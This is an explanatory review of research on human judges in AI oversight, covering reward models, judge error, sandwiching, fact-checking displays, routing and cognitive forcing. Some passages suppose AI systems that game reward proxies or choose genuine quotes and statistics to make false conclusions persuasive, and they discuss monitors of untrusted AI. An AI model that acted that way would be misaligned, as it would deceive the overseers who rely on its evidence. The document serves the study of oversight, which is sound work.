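# Improving human judgements in AI oversight: tools, choice of judges and number of judges

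## How human judgements become training signals, and how they go wrong

Developers of AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents rely on judges, the paid workers and subject experts who compare or rate outputs, check them for mistakes, or flag dangerous behaviour. Judges' ratings, preferences and verdicts form the oversight signal, which developers use to train AI systems, evaluate them and monitor them in use. Judges make errors, and a system trained on the signal can learn those errors.

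Judging AI behaviour has become harder. In early experiments, a judge watched two short clips of a simulated agent and picked the better one. A judge today may face a long record of an agent's actions, or code from a project they have never seen. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe the human judge as "fast becoming the weak link". Researchers try to improve human judgement in AI oversight by changing what judges see before they decide, which items they receive, how many of them judge each item, who the judges are, and how their votes are combined.

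### From one choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train models on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to them. Finally, they optimise the language model to score well on the reward model.

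The usual reason for asking judges to compare answers, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is that people often find comparisons easier than scores and make them more reliably. When a judge reads a request and two answers, A and B, and picks A, the dataset records only that A was chosen and B rejected, so much of what the judge thought is lost. Lambert notes that even when judges grade how strongly they prefer an answer, developers most commonly keep only which answer they preferred. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let judges mark two clips as equally good or as incomparable, and dropped the pairs marked incomparable.

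The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a request and an answer. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to choices:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a judge prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to give the highest probability it can to the choices judges made across many recorded pairs. The predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change them. A reward therefore doesn't measure quality on an absolute scale.

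In the last step, the AI system generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to look at these answers, because the reward model generalises from the judge's choices to answers the judge never saw. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after it has stopped tracking what people want.

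The effect of a wrong choice on training depends on the kind of error. Suppose answer A is correct and 80 of 100 judges choose it over B. A reward model fitted to that pair alone would score A higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. If the judges hurry and only 60 choose A, the gap shrinks to about 0.4. The signal is weaker but still favours A, and more data can make up for the loss. If B is wrong but better written, and 60 judges choose it for that reason, the gap is about 0.4 in B's favour, and training will make answers like B more common. Collecting another thousand verdicts of the same sort would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

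When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model, they allowed for human error by assuming that a judge has a constant chance of making a mistake, however obvious the better clip is. This assumption suits hasty judges but does not correct for judges who reliably favour the wrong answer.

RLHF is now only one of several methods used to train a model after the first, general stage. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used where results can be checked for correctness, as in much of mathematics. Human preferences therefore matter most on tasks where no such check exists, and human judges also tend to have trouble telling whether an output is right on those tasks.

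### Verdicts in evaluation and monitoring

Human judgements also shape AI systems in other ways. Shi and colleagues list filtering the text on which developers first train a model, and constitutional AI, in which an AI judge applies principles that people wrote. People also audit finished systems and supervise agents while they work.

Monitoring puts a different strain on judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a set-up in which automated filters watch an AI system that its developers do not fully trust, and a person confirms any costly step the filters call for. That person often does not know the code under review, and may see almost entirely harmless material, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. Random slips matter more here than in training, because one careless approval of a harmful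 action can be enough to cause an accident, while one careless click hardly changes a reward model trained on thousands of choices.

### Random and systematic error

Combining independent judgements reduces random error, which differs from judge to judge, but it does not remove systematic error, which pushes many judges in the same direction.

Let n judges score the same output on a numerical scale, and compare the average of their scores with the output's true quality. Three quantities determine how far off the average will be. The shared bias, b, is the amount by which judges miss on average, over all items. The variance, σ², measures how widely one judge's misses scatter around b. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far two judges' misses on the same item go together: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. Then

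expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging does not change b, so it contributes b² to the formula. The variance of the average is the sum of n individual variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances between judges of ρσ² each, all divided by n², which simplifies to the second part. The formula assumes that all judges share the same b and σ² and that every pair has the same ρ, which is only roughly true of real panels.

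The first term, b², comes from the error that the judges share. If judges overrate long answers by a point, a panel of them will too, however large it is.

The term ρσ² is easier to overlook. Most judges overrate some items, such as an answer containing a confident false claim, and underrate others, such as a correct proof in clumsy prose. These errors may cancel across many items and so not show up in b, but they remain on each item, and the reward model receives them item by item. Both b² and ρσ² count as systematic error here.

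Only the remainder, σ²(1 − ρ)/n, is random error. It arises when, for example, one judge is tired or misreads a line, and it falls towards zero as judges are added.

In an invented example on a ten-point scale, b = 1, σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.2. One judge has an expected squared error of 5.0. Three judges reduce it to 2.9 and ten to 2.1. Adding more judges could never bring it below 1.8, but halving the bias with ten judges would reduce it to about 1.4.

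The designs for improving judgements act on different terms:

| Design | Term it can reduce | How |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and information for the judge | b and σ² | Evidence can correct a mistake that every judge would make; a checklist can prevent slips |
| Choosing the judges | b, σ² and ρ | Accurate judges miss by less; judges who differ from one another miss on different items |
| Adding judges | σ²(1 − ρ)/n only | Independent slips cancel |

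None of these reductions is guaranteed. A tool that gives every judge the same wrong hint makes them err together, and training can teach a whole panel the same mistake. The distinction between shared and private error also applies when judges choose between two answers by majority vote, although the arithmetic is different. If each judge is right less than half the time on an item, adding more independent judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

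Many things could contribute to b and ρ. AISI names judges' prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds distortions that psychologists have studied for decades. An irrelevant third option can shift a preference between two others. A number seen beforehand can pull an estimate towards it (anchoring). People also stop searching once they have found something good enough. But the proposal notes that researchers have rarely applied this literature to how people evaluate open-ended text, so the size of each effect in AI oversight is mostly unknown.

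Lack of expertise may be the worst of these sources. Judges who can neither run a piece of code nor tell from reading it whether it works have to go by how it looks, so they will tend to be fooled by the same things. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that for research tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness, and training on it directly is not enough.

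### Measuring judges against known answers

Judges who share a systematic error agree with each other, so a study that measured only agreement would count their mistake as a success. To separate accuracy from agreement, experimenters need ground truth, a correct answer known to them but not to the judges.

Oversight matters most where nobody knows the correct answer. As Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, if developers had a source of truth, they would train on it directly and could skip the judges. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. The false answers must be plausible, or the judge will succeed just because they are easy to rule out. The judge also needs something to check, because no procedure can help a judge decide how a coin landed if only the advisers saw it.

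Researchers call the usual form of this design sandwiching, because the AI system is better at the task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts judge the system's outputs, or answer questions with its help, using the procedure being tested. They cannot consult the experts, who score the result afterwards, either directly or through an answer key they prepared. If the procedure works, the non-experts come closer to the expert answers than they would unaided, and ideally closer than the AI system does alone. The non-experts represent all of humanity in the future, when a system may outperform every available expert and nobody could reliably score the result.

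Irving and Askell's own proposal is similar, but uses human experts in place of the AI. In a procedure called debate, two experts argue for opposite answers before a lay judge, and one of them lies. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The experimenters knew the answer, so they could see that the verdict was wrong and trace the reason. In real oversight, the same verdict would have gone into the data as correct.

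Few tasks are suitable for sandwiching. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks for their study of human and AI judgement. They required that at least 90% of the reference answers, which came from experts or curated answer keys, be correct. They also required that the AI model used for screening score below 70%, so that human judges had errors left to catch. The most common reason for excluding a benchmark was that the model scored too high. On one test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, it scored 95.8%. As AI systems improve, fewer tasks remain on which experts still outperform them, as sandwiching requires.

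Value-laden questions are a further problem because experimenters may have no answer key, though a partial one is sometimes enough. In Irving and Askell's example of job applications, experimenters may not know whom an employer should call back, but they can say that the decision should not depend on whether the name sounds white or African American, and they can test judges for that. Irving and Askell also suggest modest expectations about which findings will carry over to future systems. A finding that one procedure beats another may well hold for longer than a finding that a procedure is right 90% of the time.

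### Where the research questions came from

In 2019, when language models could not yet sustain a real argument, Irving and Askell of the AI company OpenAI proposed studying the human side with people playing the parts of the machines, and asked social scientists to help. Researchers still organise the field around their questions about judges. How well does a person picked at random judge without training? Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones, preferably with a filter that needs no answer key once in use? Does skill at judging in one domain carry over to another? Which kinds of training help, and do teams do better than individuals?

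Irving and Askell hoped that one might find, train or assemble "superjudges", by analogy with forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. Brief training in probability improved forecasters in general, with effects still visible one to two years later, and putting the best forecasters into teams made them better still. The analogy is only suggestive, because much of what judges of AI must assess never gets resolved as cleanly as a forecast, which can eventually be checked against what happened.

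AISI's agenda covers these questions within a common set-up. An AI model produces outputs whose quality someone could in principle establish. The model has more expertise than the people who judge it and is stronger than any AI assistants that help them. The task is to design a process whose verdicts still push the model towards good outputs. AISI asks whether to weight judgements by the judges' confidence, whether to pool them, whether discussion before a verdict helps, and whether spending more time on each item justifies collecting less data. It also asks what judges gain from questioning the model, and whether people with an AI assistant ignore it or follow it uncritically. The agenda is part of The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control.

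In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including researchers at the institute, argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training, but that their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context; their values differ and are open to dispute; they can attend to and process only so much material; their counterfactual reasoning is limited; and they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise.

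Most of these fit the error formula fairly easily. Biased judgement contributes to b, wandering attention to σ², and a lack of expertise shared by all the judges to both b and ρ. Limited counterfactual reasoning, or difficulty working out what would have happened had the AI system acted differently, could contribute to any of them. Contested values do not fit, because the formula treats every difference between judges as a departure from one true score, and two people who disagree about what is fair may both have judged without error.

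## Showing judges evidence, explanations or verdicts

An AI system that helps judges check an output may find web pages, quote from them, reason from the quotes to a verdict and give the verdict a confidence score. The designer of the judges' screen can show all of this or only part. All judges of the same item then see the same assistance, meaning any information or tool a judge gets before deciding, so the designer's choice can reduce or increase the errors they share.

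Fact-checking is a good task for experiments on this question because trained checkers can establish whether a claim is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed different groups of judges different parts of the same AI fact-checker's output and measured each group's accuracy.

### The sentences and the fact-checker

The test set held 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Judges saw the user's request, the full answer and the sentence to check. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the judge must check a sentence about nutrients that feed algae. Three people specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the ground truth.

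The judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Jain and colleagues screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The judges could do their own research online. The rating scale had finer options such as "unsupported" and "disputed", but the analysis treated any rating less favourable than "accurate" as "inaccurate". It also counted "can't confidently assess" as an error.

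The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on demonstrations written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotes from the results.
4. It explains, claim by claim, whether the quotes bear the claim out, and rates each claim.
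5. It rates the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is.

A single run can go wrong by chance, so the researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence. A program threw out runs with a faulty format, which left about 33 on average. The most common rating among the remaining runs became the AI verdict, and the share of those runs that gave this rating became the confidence score. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Because there are only two possible ratings, the score cannot fall below 0.5. The scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often the verdict was right.

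### Routing by confidence

Over the whole set, the AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences. Unaided judges were right on 75.1% individually, and on 80.6% when each sentence was decided by majority vote. In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, given while the work was under way, Bridgers (2024) described the set-up as a form of sandwiching.

The judges did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low, even though these averages might lead a developer to drop them. Jain and colleagues therefore used routing, which means deciding item by item whether the human or the AI verdict counts. Their rule uses a single threshold. If the AI's confidence is above it, the AI's verdict stands. Otherwise the judges decide.

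At a threshold of 0.62, 280 of the 1,918 sentences went to the judges. The AI fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, or about 169. The judges' majority vote was right on 71.3%, or about 200, a gain of roughly 30 correct verdicts. The AI alone had about 1,682 right over the full set, so the total rises to about 1,712, or 89.3%. The same sum in general form is

gain = share of items routed × (judges' accuracy − AI accuracy on those items)

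which here gives 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The formula also explains why raising the threshold does not keep helping. A higher threshold sends the judges more sentences, but the AI is more accurate on the additional ones. The AI fact-checker was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, and the judges could not match that. Even if the judges had been right on all 280 of the other sentences, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

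Humans and AI together were more accurate than the better of the two alone, a result researchers call complementarity. It depended on a confidence score that tracked accuracy and on judges whose accuracy did not drop sharply on the same sentences as the AI's. Other tasks may not meet both conditions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained only 0.4 points from routing on a mixture of knowledge, reading and deception tasks.

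### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Assistance can raise judges' average accuracy while making their judgements worse on some items. In her talk, Bridgers described how to detect this by separating the items the AI got right from those it got wrong, then comparing judges with and without assistance on each group.

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues concluded that a display caused over-reliance if judges who saw it were significantly less accurate than unaided judges on sentences where the AI verdict was wrong. Under-reliance means failing to use the assistant when it is right, and they measured it as the errors judges still made on sentences where the AI verdict was correct.

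The over-reliance measure compares assisted judges with unaided ones, while the under-reliance measure compares them with a perfect score, so almost any display will show some under-reliance. Many researchers also use a simpler measure of over-reliance, the rate at which people accept wrong advice. This rate includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own. Suppose 40 of 100 judges would get an item wrong unaided, and 45 get it wrong after wrong advice. The acceptance rate is 45%, but the advice raised the error rate by only 5 percentage points. Figures from studies that use different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

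### Ten displays

To compare displays, Jain and colleagues divided their pool of judges into ten groups that did not overlap, with about 72 people taking part in each. Every group worked on sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, and the main analysis covers the 280 at or below 0.62. One group had no assistance. The others saw a box containing some of these parts:

- search results, with links and short extracts
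- evidence, the quotes the fact-checker had selected
- reasoning about each claim
- the AI verdict
- the confidence score

The box always warned that its contents could mislead. One group saw two full traces, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. (A trace is the fact-checker's written-out work, here without the confidence score.)

In the table, "better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the unaided group. Percentages are the accuracy of individual judges.

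| What judges saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3%, better | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict only | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
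| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84%, better | worse |
| Two displays with reasoning, confidence or both, but no verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Two traces for opposite verdicts | 64.9%, no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Only search results with quoted evidence improved judges' accuracy overall. They raised it when the AI verdict was right and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. Judges who were shown these results saw the material the fact-checker had gathered but had to draw their own conclusions.

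The display with evidence, reasoning and a verdict produced the highest accuracy where the AI was right (86%), but its overall accuracy was only 69.8%. The AI verdict was right on 60.5% of the sentences, which contribute about 52 of the 69.8 points at 86% accuracy. The other 39.5% of sentences contribute about 18 points, so judges were right on roughly 45% of them, compared with 61.5% for unaided judges. A majority vote would probably do even worse on these sentences, because individual accuracy is below half.

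The evidence is weaker that a verdict is safe to show alone but not with a confidence score. The estimated harm from showing both was statistically significant, but it was hardly larger than the non-significant harm from one of the other displays. Showing the verdict alone may well cause some over-reliance that the experiment was too small to detect.

Showing judges two opposing traces had no measurable effect. Judges may have ignored them because the text was twice as long as in the next longest display and because Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Plain search results were no more useful, perhaps because the judges could search for themselves.

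Judges took longer with every kind of assistance than without it, and longest with search results alone. The researchers also offered some judges a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unaided judges with the bonus did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave a significant advantage over working unaided (72.4% against 68.9%).

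The ten groups were too small to give each sentence enough verdicts for a majority vote, so Jain and colleagues tested the evidence display again with 264 people. Individual judges were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. Their majority vote was right on 84.5%, or about 237 sentences, which is about 67 more than the AI fact-checker got right. This raises accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

### What happened when the judges improved

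In a third wave, the researchers drew judges from the same pool, whose members had by then done more fact-checking for this study and for other teams. Individual judges working unaided were now 82.7% accurate on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing still worked, and it reached 90.3% accuracy when unaided judges decided by majority vote.

Evidence, however, no longer helped. With it, the routed total was 90.5%, not significantly different from the total without it. The most leading display, which showed everything including the verdict and the confidence score, now made judges less accurate overall. Those who used it were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, against 74.1% for unaided judges. Routing with these judges still beat the AI alone, at 88.9%, but a developer would have done better to give the judges no assistance.

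The judges had probably learned to find for themselves the evidence that the display used to show them, while a wrong verdict could still mislead them. Practice may not explain the whole rise. The judges in each wave came from the same pool but weren't all the same people, and weaker judges may have been less likely to return. Either way, a developer needs to retest a display that helped one group of judges when the group changes.

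### Weak points of the study

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave about the best result on 1,918 sentences, then reported the result on those same sentences, which they acknowledge. Part of the 1.6-point gain may therefore be luck, but probably not all of it, since a range of thresholds beat the AI alone and later waves of judges also produced a gain at 0.62. The later waves used the same sentences and confidence scores, though, so they don't show how the threshold would perform on new sentences.

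The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is harder to attribute to the evidence display. The 89.3% comes from unaided judges in the first wave, and the 91.3% from a later run open to previous participants. Unaided judges reached 90.3% in the third wave, so practice could explain perhaps half of the difference.

The ten-group experiment gives a cleaner comparison because nobody saw more than one display. Showing evidence raised accuracy by 6 points (p = .023). This would count as significant if it were the only comparison, but the experiment compared nine displays with one unaided group, and a strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about .006. Evidence was also significantly better than only two of the other displays, the verdict with confidence and the opposing traces. The case for showing evidence therefore depends more on how results differed between right and wrong AI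 verdicts than on overall accuracy.

That split is also flawed, because the researchers sorted sentences by the fact-checker's final verdict rather than by the quality of the evidence it found. A fact-checker can find the right page and then misread it, in which case its verdict is wrong but a judge who sees the quote may well get the answer right. The 64.0% on "wrong" sentences mixes such cases with others in which the quotes themselves were misleading, so it does not show how judges cope with bad evidence. The fact-checker was also not trying to deceive anyone. An AI system that picked genuine quotes to support a false conclusion would be a much harder test of this display, and that test matters most for overseeing systems that may not be trustworthy.

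A few of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The first-wave majority vote's accuracy on the full set is 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, though both are below the AI's 87.7%. Unaided accuracy in the ten-group experiment is 67.3% in the text and 69.3% in a caption. The results for right and wrong verdicts are consistent with 67.3%.

### Retrieved passages or an explanation

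Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar main pattern with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They used claims that people had written to fool others, half of them true, and gave each judge 20. One group of 16 judges saw only the claims. Other groups of 16 also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation with a verdict, both, or two explanations arguing opposite sides.

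Accuracy was 59% for judges who saw only the claim, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation also took far less time, about one minute per claim against two and a half. By these averages it looks like the better tool. Splitting the claims by whether the explanation reached the right verdict changes the picture:

| What judges saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
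|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, judges were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they noticed nothing odd. Adding the source paragraphs raised their accuracy to 43%, but the increase was not significant, and they still did worse than judges who had only the paragraphs. Opposing explanations removed the over-reliance, but lowered accuracy by 14 points on claims where the single explanation would have been right. The single explanations gave the correct verdict on 78% of claims, so judges who read them were on average slightly less accurate than the AI they were supposed to check.

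The groups were small, and only about a fifth of the explanations were wrong, so each figure in the last column rests on perhaps 70 verdicts. Yet the pattern matches the one in the Google DeepMind study, which used a different model and different claims. Retrieved text alone made a large difference for Si and colleagues but almost none for Jain and colleagues, probably because the unaided judges in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web, while those in Si and colleagues' study had only the claim.

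The judges' comments help explain the over-reliance. Many found a wrong explanation convincing because it contained quotes from the passages, even where the quotes or the reasoning were faulty. Judges who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. A stronger model would presumably contradict itself less often, which would make its wrong explanations harder to spot.

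Retrieval also has limits, since the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to settle the claim in only 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, both the explanations and the judges were right less often.

Later work has asked whether people use evidence when they have it. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested answers from language models with and without explanations and sources. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), they found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced over-reliance when the model was wrong. But Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that these participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. They suspect that much of the benefit came from seeing the names of reputable sources rather than from reading the sources.

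Warren and colleagues therefore put the documents themselves into the task window, without naming the sources. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims and saw an AI prediction for each one. Half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants accepted 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation changed these rates significantly.

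Explanations did reduce how much people read. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, against 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The experiment suggests that explanations are less dangerous when people can easily open the evidence, but it cannot establish this because every participant had the evidence. Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than judging whether the claim was true. The researchers had asked for that judgement in early trials, but changed the question because several participants became absorbed in the documents and paid the AI little attention. The original question might have been more interesting for studying oversight.

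Participants also tended to trust documents that contained statistics, though they did not know where the numbers came from. This is relevant to the gap in the Google DeepMind study, because an AI system could make its evidence more persuasive by choosing passages that contain figures.

Xu and colleagues, a group led by a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, tried a display somewhere between evidence and a verdict. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed judges its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Judges' accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3%, marginally above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. As with the evidence display, there was no sign of harm, but the judges' unaided accuracy was too low to fall much. Xu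 and colleagues conclude that judges were mostly adopting correct suggestions and seldom catching the AI's mistakes, which makes the display a weak check on the AI.

### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

A designer who wants judges to see the verdict can still delay it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They called it cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for devices such as checklists that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. They assumed that people rarely examine each piece of advice and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is.

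The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. The simple displays showed the advice and an explanation immediately. In one of the three forcing designs, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the advice, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

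When the AI's advice was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple displays, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing thus recovered about half of the accuracy lost with the simple displays. It also cut the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%.

Over all the meals, however, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points where the advice was right. The participants had become more sceptical of good and bad advice alike. A monitor who must catch a rare dangerous action might accept that trade-off, but someone labelling thousands of ordinary answers for training would spend more time without becoming more accurate.

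The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer-first design is best. That design does have a practical advantage, though the experiment wasn't meant to measure it. Because judges first answer without help, a developer who keeps those answers can see, item by item, whether the advice changed them for better or worse, without recruiting a separate unaided group.

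Participants also trusted and preferred the designs with which they did worse when the advice was wrong, so they liked forcing less the better it worked. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly from forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forcing to plans proposed by AI writing assistants, warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

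Jain and colleagues see their evidence display as related to forcing, since a judge who gets quotes and no conclusion has to do the analysis. But forcing only postpones the AI's verdict, so a judge can still abandon a correct first answer after seeing it, while the evidence display never shows a verdict. This means judges also miss the help of correct verdicts. In the Google DeepMind study, on the sentences where the AI was right, judges were 79% accurate without the verdict and 86% accurate with it.

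Effort seems to matter in both approaches. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the task from scratch. A quote next to the claim makes checking easier, while a forcing design slows thoughtless acceptance without making checking easier. This may be one reason forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

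## Dividing items between human and AI judges

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, routing gained about 1.6 points over the AI alone. How good that result is depends on how much any routing rule could have gained. If a human judge and an AI judge are each right 65% of the time but fail on the same items, combining them gains nothing. Shi and colleagues measured how far human and AI errors overlap on eight tasks related to AI safety, then tested whether assistance and routing could make use of the cases where the two differed.

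### Opportunity, risk and perfect routing

A router's choice matters only on items where one verdict is right and the other wrong. Shi and colleagues define two shares:

Ω = P(human right, AI wrong)

R = P(human wrong, AI right)

Sending an item to the human corrects a mistake if the AI is wrong and the human is right (Ω, the opportunity), but introduces one if the AI is right and the human is wrong (R, the risk). A router that starts from the AI's verdicts therefore improves accuracy only if it sends the human more Ω items than R items.

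A perfect router would choose the right verdict whenever either source had one. Its accuracy would equal the AI's accuracy plus Ω, which is the same number as the human's accuracy plus R. It would beat the AI by Ω and the human by R, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these:

ceiling on gain = min(Ω, R)

The eight datasets contained 3,957 items. Some were questions about local customs or about facts that take a web search to find. For others, judges had to decide which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had been deceptive. The researchers recruited 416 judges through Prolific and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The main AI judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

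| Unassisted judges and Sonnet | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Perfect routing would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, because the human and the AI are both wrong on the other 22.0% of items. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0%, of items, and perfect routing would reach about 87%. The extra shared errors therefore lower both Ω and R by nine points.

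Even so, pairing the AI judge with people was more useful than pairing it with a second AI. The errors of a human committee and an AI judge had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although the committees were less accurate overall than either model.

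However, this ceiling overstates the possible gain because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's errors, so pairing it with an AI judge that is 65% accurate would give an Ω of 17.5%, more than the 12.7% the human judges achieved. No router could exploit this, since nothing distinguishes the lucky tosses from the unlucky ones. Some of the human judges' 12.7% must be luck of this kind, but not all of it. On household-robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, the human judges rightly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that they accepted. General caution explains part of this difference, since the human judges also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that they accepted.

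### Fewer corrections with assistance

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of assistance. In one, judges saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They hoped that seeing alternatives would help judges notice when the leading answer was wrong. They shuffled the list and hid the AI's confidence to avoid steering judges towards the AI's top answer.

The other form gave parts of the task to the judge. Gemini split the question into subtasks, answered each one, and gave each answer a confidence score based on repeated runs. High-confidence answers were filled in for the judge, who could edit them and had to supply answers for the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either split the unresolved subtasks further or combined the answers for the judge to review.

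The table compares each form of assistance with unassisted judging. In each comparison, the AI judge is the model that supplied the assistance. The accuracies on items the AI got right, and the assisted values in the last three rows, were calculated from the published figures.

| | Unassisted, against Sonnet | Candidate list | Unassisted, against Gemini | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
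| Human accuracy where AI right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Human accuracy where AI wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Ω | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| R | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Perfect routing | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With either the candidate list or subtasks, judges lost around 15 points on the items the AI got wrong, where a human check is most useful. They also agreed with the AI more often where it was right, so the first row shows little difference for the list and a small gain for subtasks. The best result that routing could achieve fell by five or six points. On unsafe detailed plans for the household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with subtasks, while it rose on safe plans. For monitoring, it is usually better to gain accuracy on unsafe plans and lose some on safe ones.

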